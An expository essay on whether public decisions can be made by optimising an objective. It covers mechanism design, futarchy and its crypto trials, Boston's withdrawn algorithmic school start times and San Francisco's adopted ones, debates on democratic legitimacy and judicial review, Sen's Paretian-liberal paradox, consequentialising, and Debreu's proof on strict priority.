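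Some goals can't be achieved under any set of rules. Maskin proved that if a goal violates a condition called monotonicity, "then no mechanism can implement it", as quoted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Eric S. Maskin Awarded Nobel Prize in Economics*. Monotonicity requires that the right choice remain the right choice when preferences change, as long as nobody now ranks it below an option they used to rank it above. Electing the honest Borda winner violates this condition. Suppose one voter in the earlier example really does rank the options B, C, D, A, so that B wins. If that voter's preferences change to B, A, C, D, then A wins, although B has not fallen in anybody's ranking.

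Mechanism design has worked best where the goal is clear and people are already exchanging money. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), researchers have used it to identify the conditions under which common kinds of auction earn the seller the most revenue. In politics, people also have to trust the designer not to misuse what they reveal. A manager who admits that a factory could produce far more may face a higher target next year. Bevan and Hood quote a saying about Soviet industry that a wise director fulfils the plan by 105%, "but never 125 per cent".

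### Policies that change who decides next

A policy can also change who will make later decisions. Acemoglu and Robinson (2013), in *Economics versus Politics*, criticise economists who recommend removing any inefficiency they find without asking how this will affect the balance of political power. Their model has two periods. The government is free to choose policy x₁ in the first, but the policy in the second, x₂, depends on who has power by then, which depends partly on x₁. If W₁ and W₂ are social welfare in the two periods, the best first policy satisfies

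W₁′(x₁) + W₂′(x₂) · dx₂/dx₁ = 0

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis includes only the first term. Suppose x measures how far a government deregulates an industry, the best level in both periods is 6, and the loss in each period is the square of the distance from 6. Each point of deregulation in the first period strengthens the industry's lobby enough to push the second-period level another half point above 6. If the government chooses 6 in the first period, the later level will be 9 and the total loss will be 9. If it chooses 4.8, the later level will be 8.4 and the total loss will be 7.2.

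Acemoglu and Robinson see this pattern in American finance. Restrictions on banks operating across state lines were inefficient, and removing some of them seems to have increased growth. But deregulation also helped an industry that was already powerful. Between 1980 and 2005, profits in finance grew by 800% after inflation, compared with 250% in other industries. Political donations from finance rose from $61 million in 1990 to $260 million in 2006. The industry then had the influence to resist new rules on the risky products that contributed to the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

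Acemoglu and Robinson make a similar argument about trade unions. Unions can make labour markets less efficient by pushing up their members' wages, but they have also helped establish democracy in several countries and acted as a counterweight to business. If unions can no longer raise wages, fewer people will join, and the counterweight will weaken. Russia's privatisation in the 1990s followed textbook economics, but it gave valuable state companies to a few well-connected owners. Acemoglu and Robinson think the resulting inequality and public anger helped Vladimir Putin build an authoritarian regime.

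Acemoglu and Robinson offer these cases as illustrations, and none can show what would have happened under another policy. The financial crisis had many causes, and Russia might have become authoritarian anyway. Opponents of almost any reform could also claim that it would have bad political effects, which are much harder to forecast than its effect on prices. Acemoglu and Robinson try to limit this by applying their warning mainly to policies that strengthen already dominant groups.

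Formally, their advice is still to optimise, with a longer horizon and a model that includes politics. But an economist who follows it has to judge which groups are too powerful. Someone who advises against weakening the unions because of the effect on future elections is giving more than technical advice, and citizens who disagree may reasonably question an economist's authority to make that judgement.

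## Whether goals can be settled before means

One way to keep experts from making decisions that belong to voters is to have voters or their representatives choose the goals, and have experts work out only how to reach them.

Central banks are the standard example. Since 1997 the British government has set the Bank of England's inflation target, currently 2%, and a committee at the Bank has chosen the interest rate. Ministers answer to voters for the target, while the committee knows more about how interest rates affect prices. Anyone can check the inflation figures against the target, and ministers can no longer create surprise inflation before an election.

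The committee still has to make value judgements. Suppose a jump in energy prices raises inflation to 6%. Bringing it back to 2% within one year would eliminate 300,000 jobs, while doing so within three years would eliminate 100,000. Both paths reach the target, so the target doesn't determine how many more job losses to accept for a quicker return. The US Federal Reserve has even more to decide. Congress gave it two main goals, maximum employment and stable prices, and the Fed itself decided in 2012 that stable prices meant 2% inflation.

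This division of labour works fairly well for central banks because almost everyone dislikes high inflation and statisticians can measure it every month. Most of what governments do has no goal so widely shared and so easily measured.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson wants to divide all of government this way. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson (2000) proposed "futarchy", in which elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and betting markets determine which policies would raise it. Hanson assumes that democracies fail largely because they are bad at pooling information, that betting markets are the best method known for pooling it, and that it is fairly easy to tell rich, happy nations from poor, miserable ones. As evidence for the markets, Hanson's short outline *Futarchy* mentions that they consistently beat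 Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson said the aim was to reform how democracies gather information and "leave the value part alone".

Suppose parliament has defined a welfare index that combines income, health and leisure on a scale from 0 to 100, and somebody proposes a national charge for driving in crowded cities. The government opens two markets, and in both, people trade a contract that pays $1 for every point of the index five years from now. Trades in the first market stand only if the government adopts the charge, and trades in the second stand only if it doesn't. Once the government decides, it cancels every trade in the market for the option it rejected and returns the money.

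When trading ends, the price is $62 in the first market and $60 in the second. Traders therefore expect an index of 62 with the charge and 60 without it, so the government adopts the charge. If Ana bought a contract in the first market for $61 and the index turns out to be 64, she makes $3 and the seller loses $3, so anyone who knows something relevant has a reason to trade.

The refunds weaken that incentive in one case. Suppose Ben has good evidence that the index would be only 58 with the charge. He could sell contracts at $62 and expect to gain $4 on each. But if his selling pushes the price below $60, the government rejects the charge and returns the money, and Ben earns nothing for having prevented a mistake. The government could fix this by deciding a small share of proposals by lottery, so that bets like Ben's would sometimes pay. But it would then sometimes adopt policies that traders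 expect to do harm.

Another objection is that the prices may reflect correlation instead of causation. Suppose a subsidy lowers the index by 1 point in good times and bad. Without it, the index would be 70 in good times and 50 in bad times, which are equally likely. Officials adopt the subsidy 80% of the time if times are good and 20% of the time if they are bad. Traders who understand all this will set these prices:

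- If adopted: 0.8 × 69 + 0.2 × 49 = 65
- If not adopted: 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50 = 54

The subsidy always does harm, but it appears to raise the index by 11 points because its adoption is a sign of good times. The problem is smaller under full futarchy, where prices determine the decision. If traders already know everything the decision depends on, they learn nothing new when the policy is adopted. The problem is more serious when officials use prices only as advice and have information of their own. In the published version of the proposal, Hanson (2013) adds that anyone who recommends policies because regressions suggest they will raise GDP should be willing to accept similar advice from markets. That is a fair reply to people who rely on simple correlations, but a randomised trial can separate cause from correlation in a way that these prices can't.

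A company that would profit from a policy might also try to get it adopted by pushing up the first price. Hanson replies that better-informed traders can profit by selling the overpriced contracts, which brings the price back down. This works only if those traders have enough money and know roughly what the contracts are worth. A company that stands to make a billion dollars from a law could afford to lose a great deal in a market where few people trade. A government can attract traders by subsidising the market, but most laws would change a national index by much less than one point, and probably no one could forecast such small differences.

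The hardest question is what goes into the index. Hanson would have elected representatives decide this and independent agencies measure it. According to *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, the index should mainly cover outcomes, but it could include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves. Parliament could subtract points for torture, whatever its results, but it could also bypass the markets by adding points for a policy it favours, such as a tariff. Hanson would let courts strike down some changes to the index's definition. Judges would then have to decide whether a tariff is a means or an end, and people who want tariffs because they value national self-reliance would say it is partly an end.

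### Trials with tokens

The main trials of futarchy have come from cryptocurrency organisations, whose members hold tokens that let them vote on rules and spending. In spring 2025 Optimism, which supports a group of linked blockchains, ran a contest between a betting market and its usual grants council. Each chose five of the same 22 projects to receive grants, aiming to increase the value of deposits in the projects over 84 days. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that both chose two of the same projects, and that deposits in the market's five grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's five. Most of the difference came from one project that the council had ranked sixth, one point short of a grant. The market also chose the project that did worst.

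The forecasts were much too high. Traders expected the market's five projects to gain about $239 million in total, and one commenter put the actual gain at about $31 million. The project with the highest forecast, $59 million, gained nothing by the official measure. Traders used play money, so they had little to lose from bad forecasts. The organisers also had to remove 4,122 suspected bots, which left 430 participants. The contest ranked projects by predicted growth rather than by how much growth a grant would cause, so a project likely to grow anyway could win. One participant in the council's vote, speaking only for itself, said the council had received little more than a list of names, which would make the council a poor comparison for the market. Optimism replied that it had advised the council to assess the projects as usual.

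MetaDAO, a platform on the Solana blockchain, goes further by letting prices decide proposals directly. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* gives the example of a proposal to cut user rewards by 70%, with a pass threshold of 3%. The proposal passes only if the token is worth at least 3% more in the "pass" market than in the "fail" market. According to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*, the number of organisations using futarchy grew from two to eight in that quarter. GnosisDAO approved a more cautious nine-month pilot, described in kas.eth's *GIP-145*. The pilot shows voters each proposal's estimated effect on the token price, but they can ignore the estimate. Because voters still make the decision, this version is more exposed to the problem of correlation.

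Groups of token holders that use conditional markets have an unusually simple objective, because most people who hold a token want its price to rise. Their experience can show whether conditional markets forecast well, but not whether a country could agree on what to forecast.

### Finding out what one wants

Under futarchy, people have to state their values before they see the policies. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that they usually can't, because people choose their values and their policies at the same time. Few people could say in general whether safe buildings matter more than cheap housing, because the answer depends on how much safety they would get and how much rents would rise. They may still be able to choose between two particular building codes, and they find out how much they value safety against low rents only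 by making such choices.

Lindblom also observed that people can agree on a policy without sharing a goal. Liberals in the US Congress supported extending old-age insurance because they wanted stronger welfare programmes, while conservatives supported it because they hoped it would reduce union demands over private pension plans. Congress might have passed nothing if it had needed to agree on an objective first.

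Lindblom therefore recommended comparing a few policies that differ only slightly from the existing one, and correcting mistakes along the way. Frisch's dialogue with politicians allows some of this correction, since the politicians can revise their weights after seeing a plan. But Lindblom's method can miss improvements that require many changes at once. If one school can't open later unless several others open earlier, a series of small changes may never reach a much better timetable.

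The economist Herbert Simon doubted that people optimise even when they know roughly what they want. In the 1950s he proposed that they "satisfice", meaning they set a standard for each thing they care about and take the first option that meets every standard. A town might look for a clinic site that costs under 2 million and is within 20 minutes of every home by bus, without deciding how much money a minute of travel is worth. If no site qualifies, the town relaxes a standard, and if good sites are easy to find, it may raise one, so its goals depend partly on which sites it finds.

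Satisficing is useful because the town can do it without knowing how good the sites it hasn't found are likely to be, or how much a better one is worth. An economist might say the town is still optimising, with the cost of searching included, but the town would need to know both things to calculate the best moment to stop.

*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), by Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, contrasts "tame" problems, such as solving an equation, with "wicked" ones, such as street crime. Someone who describes street crime as a shortage of police has more or less proposed hiring police, and someone who describes it as a lack of opportunity has proposed a different solution. People can't agree on the problem first and look for solutions afterwards, because most of their disagreement is about what the problem is. A wicked problem also has no point at which it is clearly solved,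 and every serious attempt to solve it has consequences that planners can't undo.

This describes many political arguments well, but it can be taken too far. Whether more police would reduce burglary is partly a question of fact, and evidence can change the minds of people who describe the problem differently. A problem can also have a tame part and a wicked part.

Discussion can change people's preferences too. In a deliberative poll, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, spend a weekend discussing the subject with each other and with experts, and answer it again. In polls that Texas electricity companies held in the late 1990s, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from about half to more than four-fifths. A planner who maximised customers' satisfaction would have built different power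 stations depending on whether the formula used the answers from before or after the discussion. Hanson could reply that the customers learned facts, such as how small the extra cost would be, while their values stayed the same. That may be true, but the questionnaire recorded only what they wanted, which mixed their values with their beliefs, and a vote on a welfare index would do the same.

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind tried to avoid writing down a goal by training an AI system only to win votes. Groups of four people played an investment game in which some started with more money than others, and the system designed a rule for sharing out the proceeds. Players tried both its rule and a rival one before voting. The AI's rule won majorities against several standard rules, including equal shares. It reduced the initial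 inequality and gave little to players who had contributed only a small share of their money. But winning votes is still an objective that somebody chose, and a rule could win three votes out of four by treating the fourth player badly. In a 2025 study of a shared resource, Koster and colleagues instead trained a system to maximise the players' total return. They then wrote a simpler rule based on what the system did, and players liked the simpler rule better because they could understand it.

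### Boston's buses and school bells

In 2017 Boston came unusually close to settling its goals first and calculating the means afterwards. It began with a competition to improve its school bus routes, which staff had drawn up by hand. Transport took more than a tenth of the school district's $1 billion budget. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes the winning program, which needed 530 buses where the manual plan had used 650. The district cautiously removed 50 buses in the first year, which saved almost $5 million while the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

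The routing problem was mostly tame. The district could limit how far children walked and how long they rode, make sure children in wheelchairs got a suitable bus, and then minimise the number of buses. Few people object to fewer buses if the service stays the same. In Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019), a district official explains that the program also let the district see how many students a policy change might affect and what it would cost.

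The district then asked the same researchers to help with start times. Since 1990 most schools had opened at about 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, so that one bus could serve up to three schools. About 74% of high school students started before 8:00, although medical evidence suggests that this is too early for teenagers. A third of elementary pupils finished after 4:00. Poorer students tended to have the worse times. Lindblom's small steps were also hard to apply in Boston, because changing one school's start time affected other schools' buses.

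The program assigns each school one start time from a list of permitted times. If t is the whole timetable, the problem is:

minimise w₁c₁(t) + … + wₖcₖ(t)

Each c measures something the district wants to reduce, such as the number of teenagers who start early, and each w is the weight the district gives it. The cost of transport depends on pairs of schools, and is lower when a bus can finish at one school and reach the next without a long wait. There are too many timetables to check them all, so the program picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for them while holding the rest fixed, and repeats this until it finds no more improvements.

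Boston Public Schools first considered choosing start times to maximise satisfaction. It asked parents and staff to score every start time from 1 to 7. The researchers rescaled each person's answers to run from 0 to 1, as relative utilitarianism does, and the district decided to count parents twice as much as staff. Respondents disagreed within every school, and each extra point of average satisfaction could require dozens more buses. The district's *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017) quotes a parent who concluded that officials should take parents' preferences "largely off the table".

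The district turned to broader goals that people had supported during the consultation. It wanted more high school students to start after 8:00 a.m., fewer elementary pupils to finish after 4:00 p.m., schools with many special-needs students to have priority, and any savings to go to classrooms, with all of this done equitably. Boston Public Schools said it had engaged about 20,000 people, but that total included more than 10,000 views of its website. Officials had met about 300 people at 17 events, and 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff had answered the survey.

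On 6 December 2017 the School Committee voted unanimously that future timetables should optimise these goals. The next evening, families saw the new times, which NBC Boston reported were different at 105 of the 125 schools, or 84%. The timetable did very well by the committee's own standards. The share of high school students starting before 8:00 would fall from 74% to 6%, and that of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. The district calculated that about 54% of students in every major racial group would start between 8:00 and 9:00, the most popular hour, according to the law professor Ellen Goodman's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* in The Regulatory Review. Under the old timetable, the highest share for any group was 39%, for white students.

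But 17 schools, mostly elementary, would open at least two hours earlier. In WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back*, the father of a five-year-old at one of them says his son's day would end at 1:55 instead of 4:10, and that with after-school care the boy could be at school for 11 hours. Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition against the plan, and parents filled a committee meeting, carrying signs such as "Families over algorithms". On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the timetable, but the district kept the new bus routes.

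### Why the timetable failed

One explanation is that the program had the wrong objective. The district's published goals did not include keeping changes small, although Bertsimas and colleagues list this among the objectives their program can handle. For example, it could penalise the square of each school's change, so that moving one school by two hours would count as much as moving 16 schools by half an hour. The city councillor Michelle Wu preferred a constraint. According to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered*, she said that no school should have to move by more than an hour from one year to the next.

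Either change would have been easy to program, but Goodman points out that more stability would have meant less equity. Many families with good start times would have kept them, and poorer families would have waited longer for better ones. Someone had to decide how much disruption the first group should accept for the benefit of the second. The committee's vote had not settled this, because "equitable" didn't specify an amount.

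A second explanation is that families had too little say. The consultation asked which times and goals people favoured, but gave them no way to try out different timetables or see what the goals would mean for their own school. In a Boston Teachers Union article, parents and students complained about a lack of transparency and respect. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, had co-signed a newspaper article criticising the process, but changed his mind after meeting the researchers. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* (2018), he argues that people would have agreed the new timetable was better overall if they had understood its aims. This seems optimistic, because a parent may understand that the plan helps teenagers sleep and still oppose it because of what it would do to a younger child's day.

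It is also possible that any plan of this kind would have failed, because the losses were large and certain for particular families while the gains were spread over the whole city. Ito reports that nearly everyone in a photograph of the protesters was white, in a district where only about 15% of students are, which suggests that many of them were defending an advantage. But the photograph shows only who came to a meeting, and civil rights groups, including the Boston branch of the NAACP, also opposed the plan. They argued that parents in low-paid jobs are less able to change their hours or pay for childcare. At one centre, after-school care for two children already cost more than $700 a month. A family could therefore get a start time that was fairer by the district's measure and still be worse off.

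Concentrated losses probably explain why the protest was so strong, but not why officials gave up a policy they had just adopted unanimously. In his letter of withdrawal, which the Dorchester Reporter printed in full in *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, Chang maintained that the timetable would have achieved its goals but said it caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". Officials under pressure have reasons to write such letters, but if Chang was sincere, officials learned how much disruption mattered to them only when they saw a particular timetable, as Lindblom would have expected. Showing families several draft timetables before the vote might have revealed the losses in time to change the goals.

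Laufer and colleagues list six choices that people who use optimisation tend to neglect. All six arose in Boston:

| Choice | What happened in Boston |
|---|---|
| Which values to include | The published goals left out keeping changes small |
| Where the decision begins and ends | The program set school hours, but not childcare or parents' working hours |
| Whose aims and decisions to consider | The district chose the weights, and some parents said they might leave its schools |
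| What to measure, and how | Schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates to the survey |
| How to simplify the calculation | The program estimated bus costs from pairs of schools and could not guarantee the best timetable |
| Whether "optimal" means justified | The researchers' paper labels the timetable the district chose "Optimal" |

The fifth choice did little harm, because the researchers disclosed their simplifications and the timetable did very well on the stated goals. A faster or more exact program would not have prevented the protests. The last choice mattered more. Bertsimas and colleagues conclude that an algorithm lets leaders decide by "an objective standard agreed upon by the community" instead of yielding to special interests. The School Committee had agreed on a list of goals, but the community had not agreed on how to weight them, and many of the supposed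 special interests were parents of young children.

### A second attempt in San Francisco

Two of the Boston researchers, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, worked with Zhen Lian on a similar problem in San Francisco. This time the district adopted the result. In 2021 it changed the hours of all its 133 schools, which saved more than $5 million a year on transport, according to *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, their paper on the project.

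The researchers no longer tried to find the best timetable. Delarue told UVA Darden that they wanted "good enough" solutions that would not badly overrun the bus budget, an approach close to Simon's satisficing. A simpler estimate of bus costs let the program produce a timetable in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. Officials could tick boxes in a spreadsheet to add constraints and see what was still possible. The researchers say that officials had many competing objectives that were "not even well-defined, let alone prioritized", and that better interactive tools were worth more than faster algorithms.

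About 27,000 parents and staff answered a survey the following year, and INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that a majority approved of the changes. It is hard to know how much of this approval was due to the method. A new California law required later start times for older students, so schools could not keep the old timetable. The pandemic had also moved teaching online, so families had to rearrange their mornings anyway when classrooms reopened.

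The researchers' tools mainly helped officials, but later work tries to make such tools easier for others to use. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) uses a version of the San Francisco problem with ten schools to test AI agents that help people explore timetables through conversation. People in such conversations usually start with particular requests rather than an objective function. They might say that their child's school shouldn't start before 8:30 and that not too much should change for everyone else, and the agent has to find out how much change is too much.

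## Rights, equal say and legitimacy

With better planning tools, Boston might have found a timetable that most families liked. Some families would still have objected, and they could reasonably have asked what entitled officials to impose it on them. A high score is a reason to think the timetable is good, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to impose it.

### Why being right is not enough

The objection has four steps:

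1. People who care about justice and argue in good faith still disagree about what their society should aim for.
2. They need a common decision anyway, because they live under the same laws.
3. Each of them has an equal claim to take part in making it.
4. So a decision binds the people who disagree with it because they had an equal say in it. Being correct is not enough to make it binding.

Waldron (2006) accepts in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* that questions about rights may have true answers. But he argues that a rule such as "the legislature's decision stands unless it violates rights" is useless when people disagree about which laws violate rights. Following Thomas Hobbes, he holds that a procedure must settle a dispute instead of restarting it. The rule "adopt whatever policy is most just" fails for the same reason.

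Waldron imagines a citizen who dislikes a new law and asks why some five hundred legislators should decide the matter. He answers that she had the same vote as everyone else in choosing them. She then asks why the legislators who agreed with her didn't count for more. He answers that majority voting gives each opinion as much weight as it can have while all opinions count equally. She can accept both answers and still think the law is wrong.

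Jeremy Waldron argues that the US Supreme Court's power to decide questions of rights is harder to justify than a legislature's. Voters didn't elect the nine justices, who also settle disagreements by majority vote, often five to four, although they represent nobody and so have no obvious claim to equal votes. He concludes that courts should not have the last word on rights in a country with a reasonably fair legislature and a public that takes rights seriously.

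The philosopher Thomas Christiano pointed out that people disagree about procedures too. Waldron replies that a society must have some procedure, so it has to weigh reasons such as fairness even if people dispute them. That is true, but the procedure then rests on an argument that some citizens reject.

In *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, Fallon (2008) defends courts as a second check on rights violations. If a legislature would pass 10 of every 100 bills that violate rights, and a court would strike down 6 of those 10, the court reduces the violations from 10 to 4 even if it is no wiser than the legislature. The court will also strike down some harmless laws, but this is acceptable if failing to protect a right is usually the worse mistake. Waldron points out that courts can also violate rights by striking down laws that protect them. In *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), the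 Supreme Court struck down a state law meant to protect African Americans from slave-catchers.

Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, argues that a society should treat its members as equals in a way that all of them can see. This requires giving them an equal say when they disagree about laws, and protecting freedoms such as conscience and expression when they disagree about how to live. It also requires an economic minimum. The same principle limits equal say, because a vote that clearly violates it has no authority at all. For example, if an assembly bars one innocent citizen from voting in the next election, the loss is small enough that a decision with some authority could outweigh it. Christiano thinks this decision has none, so a court may overturn it, provided that courts reliably stop such laws and let others pass. He is not sure that American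 courts do.

### Fair procedures and good results

Instrumentalists think a procedure deserves respect only for its results. Waldron quotes Joseph Raz, who would entrust rights to whichever procedure is likely to enforce them best, and John Rawls, who judged a procedure by "the justice of its likely results". Richard Arneson adds that a vote is a small amount of power over other people, and that nobody is entitled to such power unless it serves those people well.

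Waldron answers that we often care who decides as well as what they decide. A passenger on a bus may know better than a mother whether her child deserves punishment, but the decision is still the mother's. Similarly, most people think a former colony should settle its own disputes, even if the old colonial power might settle some of them better.

David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that part of the point of voting is that it tends to produce better decisions than chance. If fairness were all that mattered, a parliament could toss a coin between two bills, which would be perfectly fair and much quicker. But he denies that knowing best gives anyone the right to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In his view, a procedure has authority if it is better than chance and no feasible alternative is better in a way acceptable to every reasonable point of view.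 Rule by the educated fails this test because people can reasonably suspect that the educated share biases that cancel out their knowledge.

A jury's verdict, for example, binds us even when it is mistaken, because trials are fair and reliable enough, whereas a private detective who knows the truth may not lock anyone up. The argument's weak point is the word "reasonable", since someone has to decide which objections count. The comparison with a coin toss is also less damaging to pure proceduralism than it looks, because a vote, unlike a coin, responds to what people think. That could be why we prefer voting even if it is no more accurate.

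### A planner who does what a vote would have done

Suppose again that Ana, Ben and Cara want library budgets of 1, 2 and 3 million, so a majority vote would choose 2 million. A benevolent planner who knows all this sets the budget at 2 million without asking them.

An instrumentalist sees no loss in this case. Planners in general are worth avoiding because they make mistakes, become corrupt and are hard to remove, but this one has none of these faults. Christiano considers a similar case with a court in place of the planner. He thinks it is better for an assembly to make a just decision than for a court to make the same one, because the assembly's decision also treats citizens publicly as equals. *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (Viehoff 2014) defends the related claim that someone who disobeys a law that citizens had an equal say in making fails to respect that equality. Nobody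 could make this complaint against Cara if she ignored the planner.

Most people would probably object to a clerk who filled in everyone's ballot exactly as they would have done. Instrumentalists can explain this reaction by saying that we have never met a clerk we could trust that far and find it hard to set that experience aside in a thought experiment. But the objection doesn't seem to depend on losing control of the result. Ana would have been outvoted anyway, but she still loses her standing as one of the three people whose decision it was.

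This standing does not outweigh everything else. If a vote would have led to a famine and the planner prevented it, few people would complain about the procedure. The planner also often cannot do "what a vote would have chosen". With the library, the clinic and the road, the planner would have to pick the order of the votes, and that choice would decide the outcome.

### Rights as limits on trade-offs

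Rights limit what anyone may decide, even when everyone has an equal say. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick treats rights as side constraints, which forbid certain acts whatever their results. Suppose a sheriff can prevent a mob from killing two innocent people only by killing a third. Under a "utilitarianism of rights", which minimises the total number of violations, the sheriff should kill the third person. A side constraint forbids it. Nozick's reason is the separateness of persons, which he takes to mean that the third person is not a resource for protecting the others. He left open whether a constraint might give way to prevent a moral catastrophe.

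Side constraints fit easily into a standard optimisation problem as limits on the feasible set. However, a limit on searching homes without a warrant would then have a shadow price, as the planner's steel did, and Nozick would deny that this number is any reason to loosen the limit.

Respecting rights can also leave everyone worse off by their own standards. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved this with an example in which two people, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*:

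| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather read the book than have Lewd read it, and Lewd would enjoy Prude's discomfort even more than reading the book. Suppose each person decides for themselves whether to read it. Prude would choose not to, which ranks "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it", and Lewd would choose to, which ranks "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the Pareto condition ranks "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it", and the three rankings form a loop.

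No choice of welfare weights avoids the problem. Both people are better off under "Prude" than under "Lewd", so any objective that rises when both are better off scores "Prude" higher, and "Lewd" can never be the best option. The optimum must be either "Prude", which goes against Prude's wishes about Prude's own reading, or "nobody", which goes against Lewd's wishes about Lewd's own reading.

One reply is that Prude and Lewd could agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd won't. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes a passage that calls this their "joint first preference", which isn't quite right because Prude would most like nobody to read it. Once Lewd has given up the book, Prude has a reason not to read it, so somebody would have to watch Prude reading to enforce the deal.

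Hillinger and Lapham argued that liberalism doesn't protect a choice that affects other people's welfare. Sen (1971), in a reply also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, called this version of liberalism an "empty box", because it protects people's freedom only when nobody objects to what they do. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* finds a similar conflict in Philip Pettit's account of freedom, and argues that excluding awkward preferences doesn't easily remove it.

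Nozick answered by keeping rights out of the social ranking. Prude and Lewd each do as they like, and society ranks only the outcomes their choices leave open. Lewd then reads the book, although both would have preferred Prude to read it. The position is coherent, and many people will accept this outcome when the shared preference is about someone else's reading.

### Putting everything into the objective

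An optimiser can reply that these objections apply only to a narrow objective, and that if rights and equal say matter, the objective should include them. Philosophers call this consequentialising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes it as taking whatever makes an act wrong under a moral theory and counting it against any outcome that contains such an act. An outcome here includes everything that happens, so a clinic chosen by vote and a clinic chosen by a planner are different outcomes, which might score 10 and 6 respectively. Even Christiano's view fits, if the vote loses its extra 4 points whenever it violates public equality.

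*In Defense of Judicial Review* also treats lost procedural legitimacy as something that better decisions could outweigh. A proceduralist will ask who decides how much weight each should get. Citizens disagree about that too, so they need a fair way to settle it before anyone can compare the two.

Side constraints are harder to convert into an objective. If the objective only counts violations, a sheriff who follows it would kill one person to stop a mob from killing two. To avoid this, the sheriff's ranking of outcomes must place one killing by the sheriff below two by the mob, while each other person's ranking places that person's own violations last.

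Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, asks whether every moral theory can take this form. He requires a single complete ordering of possible worlds, such that the right acts are always the ones that lead to the best available world. He proves that a theory fits this form exactly when it meets three conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | A theory that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent neutrality | Anyone facing the same options ought to choose the same way | Side constraints against one's own violations |
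| No moral dilemmas | At least one option is always right | Absolute rights that can conflict |
| Dominance | If x is right and y is wrong when both are available, y is never right when x is available | Accepting any option that is good enough |

Brown illustrates the last row with a rule that accepts any option with at least 80% of the wellbeing of every alternative. If the options offer 100, 80 and 120, the option worth 80 is wrong, because it falls short of 96 (80% of 120). If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the option worth 80 becomes right. The option worth 100 is right in both cases, so no fixed score can produce this pattern, as it would have to rank the options worth 100 and 80 equally in the second case but not in the first.

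Brown concludes that consequentialism has content because it rules out some moral views. Defenders of consequentialising have replied that theories that allow unavoidable wrongdoing are implausible anyway, or that rankings may contain cycles or differ from person to person. Letting rankings differ may work for personal morality, but a planner needs one objective for the whole society. Constraints work better for a planner. Each official can have a different feasible set, which excludes that official's own violations, and the set is empty if every option violates a right.

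Even a perfect match would not show that the maximising version explains why acts are wrong. The philosopher W. D. Ross thought that breaking a promise is bad only because it is wrong, in which case its badness cannot explain why it is wrong. The method also works in reverse, since a follower of Immanuel Kant could "Kantianise" utilitarianism by defining respect for humanity as whatever maximises happiness.

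### Strict priority and Debreu's proof

Some people would give a right so much weight that nothing could outweigh it. According to *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, an absolute rule against lying becomes, roughly, an infinite penalty for one's own lies. Infinite penalties work badly under uncertainty because a one-in-a-million chance of an infinite loss has the same infinite expected loss as a certainty. A government using them could not rank a court system that very rarely violates a right above one that often does.

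Strict priority avoids this by using income only to break ties in liberty. As with the cinema seats, such a ranking has no utility function if both goods vary continuously, which the economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954. Let liberty l and income y each take any value from 0 to 1, and suppose a function u did represent the ranking. The proof then takes three steps:

1. At any level of liberty, more income is better, so u(l, 0) < u(l, 1). There is a gap between these two numbers, and every gap contains a fraction. Pick one for each level of liberty.
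2. If l′ is greater than l, then u(l, 1) < u(l′, 0), because any extra liberty outweighs any income. The gaps therefore never overlap, and every level of liberty has a different fraction.
3. But one can arrange all the fractions in a list, and Georg Cantor proved that nobody can do this with all the numbers from 0 to 1. There are too few fractions to go round, so u cannot exist.

Even a very large weight on liberty doesn't give it strict priority over income. If liberty counts a million times as much as income, a gain in liberty of less than a millionth of a unit is still outweighed by a full unit of income. Rizza gets round the theorem by using utilities that are not ordinary real numbers, and a computer can do so by maximising liberty first and then income. A government could also round liberty to 100 levels and maximise 2 × level + income, but it would ignore any loss of liberty too small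 to change the level.

The priority of liberty over income is therefore a bigger obstacle than the theorem. When liberty varies continuously, two options almost never tie exactly on liberty, so income would almost never affect the choice. The government would accept universal poverty for a barely measurable gain in liberty. Rawls gave liberty this kind of priority, but only for a short list of basic liberties and in societies with reasonably favourable conditions.

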